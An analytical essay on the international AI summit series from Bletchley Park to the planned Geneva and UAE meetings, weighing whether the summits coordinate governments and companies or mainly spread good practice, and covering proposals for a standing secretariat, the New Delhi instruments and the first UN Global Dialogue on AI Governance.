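# What multilateral AI summits achieve: coordination or exchange of good practice

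## The AI summits since 2023 and the two things they might do

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence with each other and with the companies that build it. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, Switzerland will host in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host in 2028. The series has no founding treaty, no organisation owns it, and each host runs its own meeting.

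The Bletchley summit focused narrowly on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and the severe harm it might do. Later hosts widened the subject and the guest list.

| Summit | Host | Official name or theme | Rough attendance | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration; plan for an international scientific report; British and American AI safety institutes |
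| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | AI Seoul Summit: safe, innovative and inclusive AI | About the same circle of governments | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries | Statement with 58 countries behind it, but not the US or UK; Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI |
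| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit: People, Planet, Progress | Delegations from more than 100 countries | New Delhi Declaration, with more than 90 countries behind it, including the US and China |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Bridging Innovation and Trust | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates, 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Not yet announced | – | – |

The attendance figures for the summits count different things. The figure of 28 often given for Bletchley covers the 27 countries and the European Union that Britain invited, not Britain itself (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*). For New Delhi, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, but India had opened its summit to the general public and held a large trade exhibition beside it. The number of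 official delegations is a better comparison with Bletchley. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, counts over 100 countries, more than 20 of them represented by a head of state.

### How a summit comes about

Countries volunteer to host the summits, as there is no rota or vote. *The AI Summit Series*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), noted ahead of the Paris summit that there was no public plan for another one after it. Switzerland's bid is typical. In January 2026 its national government, the Federal Council, confirmed in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it wanted to hold a summit in Geneva. It had prepared the bid with India and left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting three weeks later, where the Swiss president secured the summit for Geneva.

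Sources differ on the UAE's role. According to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text, the UAE will host the 2028 summit and co-chair the one in Geneva. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi meets President of Swiss Confederation* mentions only a Swiss "interest in partnering". In April 2026, *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) still described the Emirati plans as unconfirmed, and the Swiss government's plan for Geneva, published in August, names no co-chair. The discrepancy is small, but it would be unlikely to arise in a body with a membership list and an office to maintain it.

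The host then picks the subject. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026), a speech given in New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider told delegates that his country had not yet decided on a focus and would welcome ideas. Six months later, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) named two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for everyone and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who ran the CERN laboratory from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate, and estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but get no say over the agenda or the political outcome. Preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" precede the summit and are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The Swiss Federal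 Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) adds that the government has deliberately kept the framework loose because the field may have changed by June.

With this much freedom, hosts tend to choose themes that suit them. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* lists the focus of each summit so far: existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social effects in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi.

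The host also chooses the guests. Britain kept its list short. France invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 leaders, executives, researchers and artists, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*.

Most summits end with a declaration, a political statement that the governments present endorse. Unlike a treaty in force, it creates no legal duty. Officials negotiate the wording beforehand. Much of this work falls to the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, who can use the visibility of the coming event to press each other for concessions. Little is left to draft by the time leaders arrive, so a government that dislikes the text can usually only decline to sign. Outsiders rarely see the negotiations, but a draft leaked in Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, recounts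 that the draft was widely discussed on the first morning and that *The Times* reported later that day on American conditions for the text. The United States reportedly wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration.

The leaders meet for a day or two. At Bletchley, ministers from all the invited governments met on the first day and issued the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed an additional statement on safety testing. The Seoul summit kept this division, with the leaders meeting by video. France and India added many other events to the official sessions. The Paris programme included two "Science Days", a "Cultural Weekend" and dozens of side events. The New Delhi event lasted six days and had more than 300 exhibitors, with the leaders' plenary and a round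 table of chief executives held on the same day.

Companies usually make their promises separately from governments. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which AI developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made voluntary promises on managing severe risks. Each developer was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold.

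No permanent secretariat takes over when a summit ends. Velasco and colleagues point out that international diplomacy usually sets up the institution before the meetings. With climate change, states first signed a convention and gave it a secretariat, which organises the annual conferences. The AI summits came first, and no such institution has followed. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their earlier memo, found the same informal arrangements still in place in July 2026 and argued that they limit what the series can achieve in the long term. Hickok and colleagues complain more specifically that nobody has the job of checking, from one summit to the next, whether participants did what they said they would.

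### Coordination and exchange of good practice

What could meetings like these achieve? There are two main candidates, and people often run them together under the word "cooperation".

Coordination means that governments or companies change what they do on the understanding that others will do the same. Take chatbots that children use. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, the leaders of the G7, a club of seven large advanced economies, called for AI systems that suit the age of the user, so that a chatbot adapts its language when a child is typing. They also wanted to move away from separate national rules and towards a common framework, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report. Suppose they carry this out. Each government then writes its rule to fit the others', and a company can build one children's mode instead of seven.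 France gives up some freedom to write the rule it would have liked best, and it does so because Japan and Canada are giving up some of theirs. (If the leaders go home and each legislates as before, the call was only a call.)

Exchange of good practice means that participants show one another what they do, and each decides whether to copy it. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's economic planning agency published a collection of successful AI applications covering more than 20 countries, which Tanner and colleagues also describe. An official in an agriculture ministry might find a project in it worth trying and adapt it for local farmers. The official can decide whether to do this regardless of what other readers do.

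A rough test for telling coordination from exchange of good practice is whether a participant would still make the change knowing that nobody else would. The agriculture official would, but a government that had changed its child-safety rule to move closer to a common standard probably would not, since a common standard is pointless if only one government follows it.

Coordination and exchange can be hard to tell apart from outside, because the difference lies in why behaviour changed, and a summit's final declaration will seldom settle that. Two countries with identical rules may have agreed on them, one may have copied the other, or both may have borrowed from a third. Exchange can also grow into coordination, since officials who have compared their testing methods for a few years may find it easier to agree on a single one.

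### A ladder for placing outcomes

A scale with more than two positions helps in judging what the summits achieve. The five steps below run from the outcome that requires the least of participants to the one that requires the most.

1. Talk. Participants set out their positions and hear those of others. Every summit produces this, and some sessions produce nothing else.
2. Shared assessment of facts. Participants accept a common account of what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. The scientific report that grew out of Bletchley, now the International AI Safety Report, is an attempt at one.
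3. Common practice. Participants come to do similar things in similar ways, whether or not anyone promised to. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) around the time of Bletchley, other countries set up their own. By early 2025 nine countries and the EU's AI Office belonged to a network of them.
4. Mutual commitments. Each participant publicly promises to do something specific, knowing that the others are promising it too. The companies' pledges in Seoul belong here. No law compels anyone to keep them.
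5. Binding duties with checks. Participants accept a legal obligation, and someone has the authority to find out whether they are meeting it.

No AI summit has produced binding obligations. The closest equivalent in AI diplomacy is a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which 55 countries negotiated outside the summits at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Schneider, who led those negotiations, told the New Delhi summit that he hoped the convention would soon enter into force. Even this treaty leaves states considerable room to fit its principles into their own legal traditions.

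Exchanging good practice can take participants as far as common practice without anyone promising anything. Mutual commitments and binding duties are deliberate coordination, provided that participants act on them. Common practice is harder to classify because it can result from either exchange or coordination. For example, a government might have founded a safety institute because it admired the British model, because it expected its partners to found their own and wanted a place in the network, or because it was going to anyway.

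Depending on its wording, a declaration can fall on almost any of the first four steps, and one summit can produce results on several of them. A higher step isn't necessarily a better result, because the ladder ranks what participants have committed to, and a solemn promise that everyone ignores changes less than a useful test that ten governments adopt.

The same scale applies to meetings outside the series. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, includes all 193 member states. The G7 is a far smaller group, and at Évian its leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure over lunch with the heads of AI companies. The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military uses of AI in The Hague in February 2023, and these have also ended in non-binding texts.

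People who follow the AI summits disagree about what they achieve and whose interests they serve. Some think the summits coordinate, because a public event with a fixed date prompts governments and companies to make commitments they would not have made alone. Others think the summits mainly spread good practice, and that this is worthwhile even if nobody ever signs anything enforceable. Sceptics say the summits mainly serve the host's reputation and the companies' business, which is why Hickok and colleagues compare them to trade shows.

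## The view that summits coordinate governments and companies

Some of the strongest claims for the summits come from people who helped to run them. Henry de Zoete, who advised the British prime minister on AI, led the government's work on Bletchley and was Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. He is one of the four lead authors of the memo that Velasco and colleagues published on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The other 26 names on it include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, two employees of Google DeepMind, and scholars in Beijing and Shanghai.

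The two GovAI papers on the series come from the same circle. Lucia Velasco wrote one alone, and four of the other's five authors also signed the memo, as did Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had earlier included the summits in a longer plan for governing frontier AI. These writers know the summits firsthand, and some have a stake in the summits having worked, so their agreement with one another should not count as independent confirmation.

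Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes three purposes of the summits. They build a common understanding of what AI can do and what harm it might cause. They give governments an occasion to make their own announcements, as when the United States issued an executive order on AI just before Bletchley. They also give countries a place to align their rules and make agreements with companies.

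Aligning countries' rules is coordination in the full sense, and Belfield thinks governments and companies both have reasons to want it. A government with strict rules worries that other countries will undercut it. A company that sells in a dozen countries doesn't want to supply the same information in a dozen slightly different ways.

### How a meeting could change behaviour

The argument starts with who attends the summits. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and most of the leading ones are American. A government that wants all of them to manage severe risks in a similar way needs the companies, the United States and China in the same talks. Claire Dennis and her co-authors reviewed the alternatives to the summits for GovAI in January 2025. The G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, sometimes invite China, but China doesn't accept them as legitimate forums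 for settling global questions. The UN includes China, but Dennis and her co-authors think it is poorly suited to detailed technical bargaining between major powers. The summit series was the only other AI forum in which China considered itself a founding member.

Companies also play a larger role in the summits than in most diplomacy. In a paper for GovAI, Velasco argues that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments could not have come from the G7 or the G20, because those are meetings of states.

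She also argues that a summit gives senior people a reason to attend if it focuses on a subject that no other forum mainly deals with. They can't go to everything, and they already have the G7, the G20, Davos, and the OECD's and UN agencies' AI meetings. Their attendance matters because they have the authority to make commitments on the spot. If the agenda spreads to the future of work, culture and innovation, the summit starts to resemble those other meetings, and the few people who can make decisions have less time for each topic.

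Rival forums have since taken on parts of this role. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) counts the G7 leaders' session with AI executives at Évian in June 2026 as only the second time in 52 years that G7 leaders had formally met company representatives at a summit, after a session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. But China isn't in the G7, and the UN's Global Dialogue, which includes China, is a much larger meeting because it includes every other country too. The combination of people at Bletchley is therefore still hard to find elsewhere. The summits' own move away from safety has been a bigger change than the growth of rival forums. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Paris as a turn from safety towards getting AI adopted.

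The claim that summits coordinate companies by setting deadlines is more specific and easier to check. In May 2024, 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. A deadline makes it harder for a company to put off its framework indefinitely, because a company that misses it has to face the governments and competitors who heard the promise when they meet again in Paris. Companies also reported their progress to Britain's AI safety institute and GovAI at a conference the two hosted in November 2024, before the deadline. Because each company knew its rivals were working to the same date, it should have worried less about being the only one to spend time on a framework.

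Some of the companies met the deadline and others did not. Even where a framework exists, the Seoul commitments may not be the reason. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Commitments made in 2024 can't have caused those earlier frameworks. Any effect of the deadline would have to appear among the other signatories, such as Meta, Amazon and xAI, or in later revisions by the three companies that already had frameworks.

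Governments also set themselves a deadline in Seoul. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. Belfield saw this as the beginnings of an international standard. The Paris summit produced no thresholds, and RUSI described even the draft statement as lacking firm commitments. One likely reason governments and companies differed is that a company can write its framework alone, while governments have to agree on a threshold with each other. A deadline helps much more with writing a framework than with reaching such an agreement. However, one company deadline and one government deadline are limited evidence for this explanation.

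Deadlines also depend on another summit following fairly soon. At Bletchley, the organisers had already arranged the Seoul and Paris summits, so companies could make promises with a known date and audience. Since then the gaps have grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. Dennis and colleagues thought that six to nine months might suit the speed of the technology. Velasco and colleagues preferred a summit every year, because two a year would wear out the organisers and leave too little time to carry out what was agreed. With a gap of sixteen months, a company that made a promise about its current models in New Delhi will probably be selling different ones by the Geneva summit.

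Velasco and colleagues also believe that the presence of heads of government strengthens the safety teams inside AI companies. A chief executive who expects a prime minister to ask about severe risks needs answers, which the safety staff can supply. This might give their work a deadline and the chief executive's support, and give them a reason to talk to their counterparts at other firms. However, Velasco and colleagues give no example of a team that gained staff, money or influence in this way. The two co-authors from Google DeepMind may have seen it happen, but outsiders can't tell, and a company might equally listen to its safety team because of a new law or an embarrassing incident.

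The last mechanism takes longer. Once a company has published a safety framework, a regulator can make parts of it mandatory. Velasco and colleagues say this has already happened with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. They say the code built on commitments from earlier summits. Charles Martinet, one of the memo's lead authors, took part in the drafting process as an independent expert, so he is well placed to know. But the EU's own law called for a code, so the summits can have influenced only its content.

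Belfield takes the idea much further. If the AI safety institutes of several countries agreed on the best way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each country wrote that method into its rules, the countries would have a common standard without negotiating a treaty. Over many years, he suggests, an international agency could take over such standards and check that countries follow them. He models this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors but grew into a system with intrusive inspections. The comparison shows that a system can start small and grow. But the IAEA already had a statute and a staff when it wrote those first safeguards, and the AI summits have neither.

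### A small core inside a large summit

None of these writers thinks the summits will go on coordinating by themselves. They want the series to stay focused on the most capable AI systems, both the United States and China to take part, and somebody to check whether past promises have been kept. Dennis and her co-authors suggest that securing existing commitments may matter more than strengthening them, because governments that face too many demands might stop attending.

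Velasco and colleagues turned these conditions into a design whose main feature is splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Countries would qualify through criteria such as AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulatory work. The memo names 15 countries and the EU as possible members, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The main AI companies would also attend, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest, with a much longer guest list and an agenda chosen by the host.

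Separate tracks would keep political negotiations and the host's public event from interfering with each other. Any political declaration would come mainly from Track 1, where a small group would be more likely than a hundred delegations to agree on something definite. The host could still hold a big public event on whatever it cares about, which is a large part of why countries volunteer to host.

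An obvious objection is that this creates a club of powerful countries that makes decisions for everybody else. Velasco and colleagues accept that a select group would have less legitimacy. They answer that countries with fewer resources already have a say on wider AI questions in global institutions, and that the second track would bring them into the summits as well. Those countries may not find this answer very satisfying, since a declaration on advanced AI would affect them too. Velasco and colleagues did avoid the narrower option of relying heavily on the existing network of safety institutes, which might make China feel shut out because it doesn't belong to the network.

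The rest of the design is meant to carry work over from one summit to the next. At present a new host can drop its predecessor's work without anyone having decided that the work was finished. Under the proposal, Track 1 countries would choose hosts two years ahead by voting on bids, and the summit would move between regions. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, much as three successive presidencies of the Council of the EU share an 18-month programme. Each host would keep the final say over what its own summit produced.

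A small standing team would stay in place between summits and work with staff appointed by each host. This should preserve contacts and records, and let someone ask companies what they had done about the previous year's promises. Belfield wants a permanent secretariat for this follow-up. Velasco and colleagues are more cautious, partly because a secretariat would have to be based somewhere. The OECD could house one, for example, but China isn't a member and might not trust it.

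Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts from the core countries would hold a smaller meeting to review new scientific findings, check progress on earlier promises and prepare proposals for the leaders. This meeting would be a sensible place to do the work on risk thresholds that governments had left for Paris, since leaders who meet for a day or two can approve a threshold but are unlikely to work one out.

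All of this takes some freedom away from hosts, which worries Velasco and colleagues. Hosts put effort and prestige into these events because they can shape them. If they had to follow a fixed programme, their leaders might lose interest, and the summits would lose the high-level attention that the theory depends on. The proposal is therefore limited to a small team and a shared plan.

### Expert hosts and a willing White House

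The achievements that support this view come mostly from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which were less than seven months apart. British officials were involved in both, and the same American administration was in office throughout and supportive of the subject. Perhaps the summit format contributed little, and an expert British team working with a willing American government could have got similar results another way.

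Velasco and colleagues concede part of this. They say that the early summits benefited from hosts who knew a lot about advanced AI, and that later hosts might not know as much. They reply that the standing team and the previous host would pass on their expertise. Dennis and her co-authors suggest pairing a country that is home to frontier companies with one that isn't. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes choosing hosts with a serious record in AI governance, ideally including a safety institute, and enough diplomatic neutrality that both the United States and China will attend.

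A standing team can't make the American government willing to coordinate. Just before Donald Trump returned to office, Dennis and her co-authors advised the French to put security at the centre of the agenda, since the new administration seemed more receptive to national security than to safety. Three weeks after the inauguration, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so its refusal to endorse the Paris one wasn't a permanent break with the series. But the New Delhi declaration involved only voluntary cooperation on a broad agenda, which is less than agreeing on limits for frontier models.

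Velasco and colleagues themselves write that sustained political will matters more than any particular structure. If so, the objection is largely right about why Bletchley and Seoul went well. The design could still maintain the meetings, contacts and list of promises when political will is weak, so that governments don't have to start again when they next want to coordinate. This benefit is more modest than the memo's opening pages suggest, and it depends on political will returning.

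### How the forecasts turned out

Dennis and her co-authors set three tests for the Paris summit: the series should have a secure future, the United States and China should take part at a senior level, and participants should show progress on their earlier promises. They called this ambitious but achievable.

The GovAI authors correctly expected India to host the summit after Paris. They also wanted governments to know the next two hosts in advance, which is again the case now that Geneva and the United Arab Emirates are to follow New Delhi. But the process for choosing hosts is no more formal than before.

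The hopes for China were also met, at least on paper, when it signed in Paris after staying out of the Seoul Declaration. The United States passed the test as worded by sending a senior official, its vice president, but he used the summit to attack the agenda that the test was meant to protect.

Safety had been described as a core component of the French programme, within the track on trust. But according to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), the organisers removed the panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and moved a discussion of Bengio's scientific report to a side event.

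Velasco was wrong to predict that the most senior people would stop giving the summits priority without a distinct subject. Besides the heads of state, IAPS lists the chiefs of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those who went to New Delhi. But she was right that a wider agenda would leave less room for advanced AI, as the changes to the Paris programme showed. It seems that a summit can attract powerful people without a narrow subject, and that getting them to agree on something specific is harder.

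The structural proposals have made the least progress. Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to name three hosts and start building a secretariat within six months, and to settle the rules on participation within a year. In their July 2026 follow-up, they were still arguing for the two tracks, the lasting secretariat and the technical meetings.

Private organisations have created rough substitutes for some of these. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-wrote the memo, founded AI Safety Connect, which meets every six months, alternately at an AI summit and around the UN General Assembly, as Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), the non-profit Partnership on AI pledged to track what participants do about their summit commitments. Such groups can publish a list of broken promises, but they can't require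 a minister or a chief executive to explain them.

Switzerland may go further. According to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), Swiss officials said at a May 2026 workshop that they wanted more continuity between summits and were considering how to institutionalize the series without duplicating the UN's work. Geneva's two priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use, divide the subject somewhat as the two tracks do. But both are themes for one large summit, and the announced plan does not include the core group of countries needed for Track 1 to work.

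## The view that summits spread good practice and that this is worth having

A large summit on prosperity and trustworthy use, like the one Switzerland is planning, could be a good place for governments to learn from each other, though it is a poor place to bargain over limits on frontier AI. Suppose a company offers a health ministry an AI system that reads X-rays, and the ministry employs nobody who can judge whether it works. A foreign official who bought a similar system two years ago can help a great deal, and neither government has to sign anything. People who hold this view regard such conversations as the summits' main business.

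Few governments have enough expertise to govern AI alone. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, that testing AI models is expensive and that often only big technology companies and state-backed institutes can do it. Experts at a workshop series described in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* argued that countries can't effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. Taken literally, that is too strong, since many countries regulate aircraft and medicines that they don't make. But those countries employ people who can understand a test report, and they can draw on decades of work by foreign regulators. AI regulators have much less to draw on, so it is valuable for them to learn what other governments have already tried.

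A government with overstretched clinics and patchy internet access may learn more from another government in the same position than from Britain or the United States. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, disinformation campaigns, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work do disproportionate harm in developing countries, but researchers have documented little of it. The Oxford group wanted a summit to commission a report, led by people from those countries, on useful applications and local risks.

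Governments also need common terms before they can write compatible rules. If one country measures the success of a medical AI system by the number of scans it reads and another by the number of cancers doctors find with it, regulators can't compare the results, let alone hold them to one standard. Some shared terms have already spread from meeting to meeting. IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* reports that in Osaka in 2019 the G20 endorsed AI principles that resembled the OECD's. The G20 includes China and Russia, which don't belong to the OECD, so the language reached governments that had not written it. But those governments still regulate AI very differently, so common terms are at most a first step.

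The last part of the argument is that voluntary sharing keeps every country taking part. Singh and colleagues report that the United States told the New Delhi summit it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for the global governance of AI, yet it endorsed the declaration alongside China and Russia. It probably would not have endorsed a text that imposed obligations. But a voluntary format isn't always enough. The United States was absent from the UN's Global Dialogue, or at most on its margins, although the Dialogue imposes no obligations either. American officials had reportedly objected to any mention of the UN in the Paris text, so they may have cared more about who hosted the meeting than about what it required of them.

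### The instruments from New Delhi

India built its summit around this kind of exchange. Seven working groups prepared guidance and platforms for governments to use afterwards, and the declaration lists these under seven headings (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). All are voluntary, and the governments "take note" of most of them, a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval.

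| Instrument | Contents | Who is behind it | Documented use since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Framework for wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation | 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it; no named operator | None |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Accounts of AI applications already in use, in a standard format | Working group on economic growth and social good; no permanent operator by April 2026 | Pilot of one listed tool in Africa, with no evidence that the Commons led to it |
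| Trusted AI Commons | Tools, benchmarks and best practices for checking AI systems | Working group on safe and trusted AI, with the OECD, Mozilla and others gathering tools | Call for tools until 31 March; no known users |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between research institutions that want to pool their AI capabilities | Participating institutions; no named secretariat | None |
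| Playbook on AI workforce development | Guidance on preparing workers, alongside principles for reskilling | Human capital working group | None |
| Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure | Reference guide, alongside principles on energy-efficient AI | Resilience working group | None |

The Global AI Impact Commons is the most developed of these. Before the summit, The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons* pointed out that it is more modest than its name suggests. Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI programme, described it as a repository of use cases that countries could share. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) quotes his larger hope of making the applications themselves "interoperable and available to the global community".

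Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India explain how the repository should work. It accepts only applications that have already produced measurable benefits, for instance for farmers, students or patients. Every entry follows the same format. It gives the project's results, partner organisations and measures of success, and lists the money, technology and staff a government would need to repeat it. Conference speeches usually leave out these practical details, which are meant to help projects that would otherwise never get beyond a successful trial.

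Their example is Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. According to the entry, it succeeded partly because it needs few resources and partly because of India's common law system, which many African countries share. Organisations were already piloting the tool in Africa when the essay appeared in April 2026, but the Commons was then only two months old, so the pilot may well have begun without it. Mittal and Singh don't say that any court found the tool there.

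Carnegie India helped to create the Commons, so the criticisms in its scholars' essay are more telling than the praise. The scholars point out that someone will have to check new submissions and update old entries, which requires a permanent institution and steady funding. They also want the Commons to include failures. If ten countries tried an AI adviser for farmers and it worked in two, a collection of success stories would include only those two, and an agriculture ministry reading it would not learn that the adviser had failed in the other eight.

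The Trusted AI Commons was at an earlier stage. Singh and colleagues describe a working group proposal for an "AI Safety Commons", apparently the same project before governments renamed it. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a framework for the Commons among the summit's outcomes. During the summit, the OECD and its partners, including Mozilla, the French AI company Mistral and Britain's AI Security Institute, invited developers to submit open-source tools for testing AI systems. The partners wanted tools that people without much technical training could use, because many existing ones are proprietary or need specialists. The OECD planned to add the best submissions to its existing catalogue and to use them in the "forthcoming" Commons. A government can therefore benefit from the tools even if the Commons achieves little.

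The Charter is harder to use because it is a statement of principles. It also has 25 endorsers, little more than a quarter as many as the declaration, which suggests that many governments were happy to note the Charter without joining it. The science network would succeed if a laboratory with few computers got time on someone else's, or if scientists in different regions started a project together, but no such case has come to light. Many ministries could be reading the two playbooks without outsiders knowing, so the lack of documented use is weaker evidence against them than against the network.

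### The first UN Global Dialogue

Five months after the New Delhi summit, governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly had created it by consensus in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI. The Dialogue's mandate is for governments and others to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned, and hold open discussions on AI governance. The United Nations' *FAQ* also lists building common approaches as an aim, but states that the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum.

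The preparations took eight months and drew 1,532 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other type of participant. The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Attendance figures for the meeting vary. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and cites the UN's web page. That page now gives over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers.

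Participants split into four groups, which discussed the opportunities and wider effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety and the compatibility of national approaches, and human rights. A government representative and someone from outside government co-chaired each group. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from the World Intellectual Property Organization said in the session on compatibility that the aim was for different national systems to be able to work together on the basis of shared evidence, not to create a single model of governance.

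António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for more than a comparison of practices, and IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He announced a child safety pledge and a network for exchanging experience in training and capacity-building, and pressed for a global AI fund. The UN also opened an online Partnerships Hub, where governments and organisations voluntarily listed more than 350 commitments and initiatives. Many of these would presumably have existed anyway.

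An EJIL: Talk! analysis examined the delegations' statements to see whether they at least agreed on the problem. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did those of Türkiye and Japan. Many delegations called for some coordination of rules, but they said very little about where governments could work to keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The one recurring request that looked capable of producing commitments was for every country to have access to AI technology and the ability to govern the terms of that access.

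These findings matter for the paper's larger argument that dialogue can be a form of governance. The G7, the G20 and the OECD have each developed their own approach to AI. The Dialogue leaves these approaches in place and gives governments somewhere to compare them, dispute them and, where it makes sense, make them compatible. For example, Brazil and Japan might both require safety tests for medical AI. If their regulators compared the tests, found them close enough and agreed to accept each other's results, exchange would have become coordination, and a company would have to pass only one test even though neither country had joined a treaty.

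However, the paper sets a strict standard for dialogue. It warns against "concurrent monologues" and says participants need at least a minimal shared understanding of the problems, which two days of prepared national statements don't easily produce. By this standard, the first Dialogue came closest on access to technology and did not come very close on human rights or security.

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging convergence:

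- AI holds great promise if governments weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it, beyond mere access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so those countries need investment and shared knowledge.
- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, deserve attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

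Few governments would object to most of this. The point about human rights is the exception, since many delegations had left the subject out of their statements. López and Tammsaar could include it because the summary contains their own observations and governments did not negotiate the text. If delegations had negotiated each sentence, they might have weakened the one on human rights considerably. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the lack of negotiation also gives the summary less political weight.

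According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a forum that includes every state has unusual legitimacy but struggles to agree on more than what all its members already accept. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that López told journalists before the meeting that the process aimed at tangible outcomes. A summary of points that most participants already accepted is a modest result by that standard, though the UN had always presented the July meeting as a first step.

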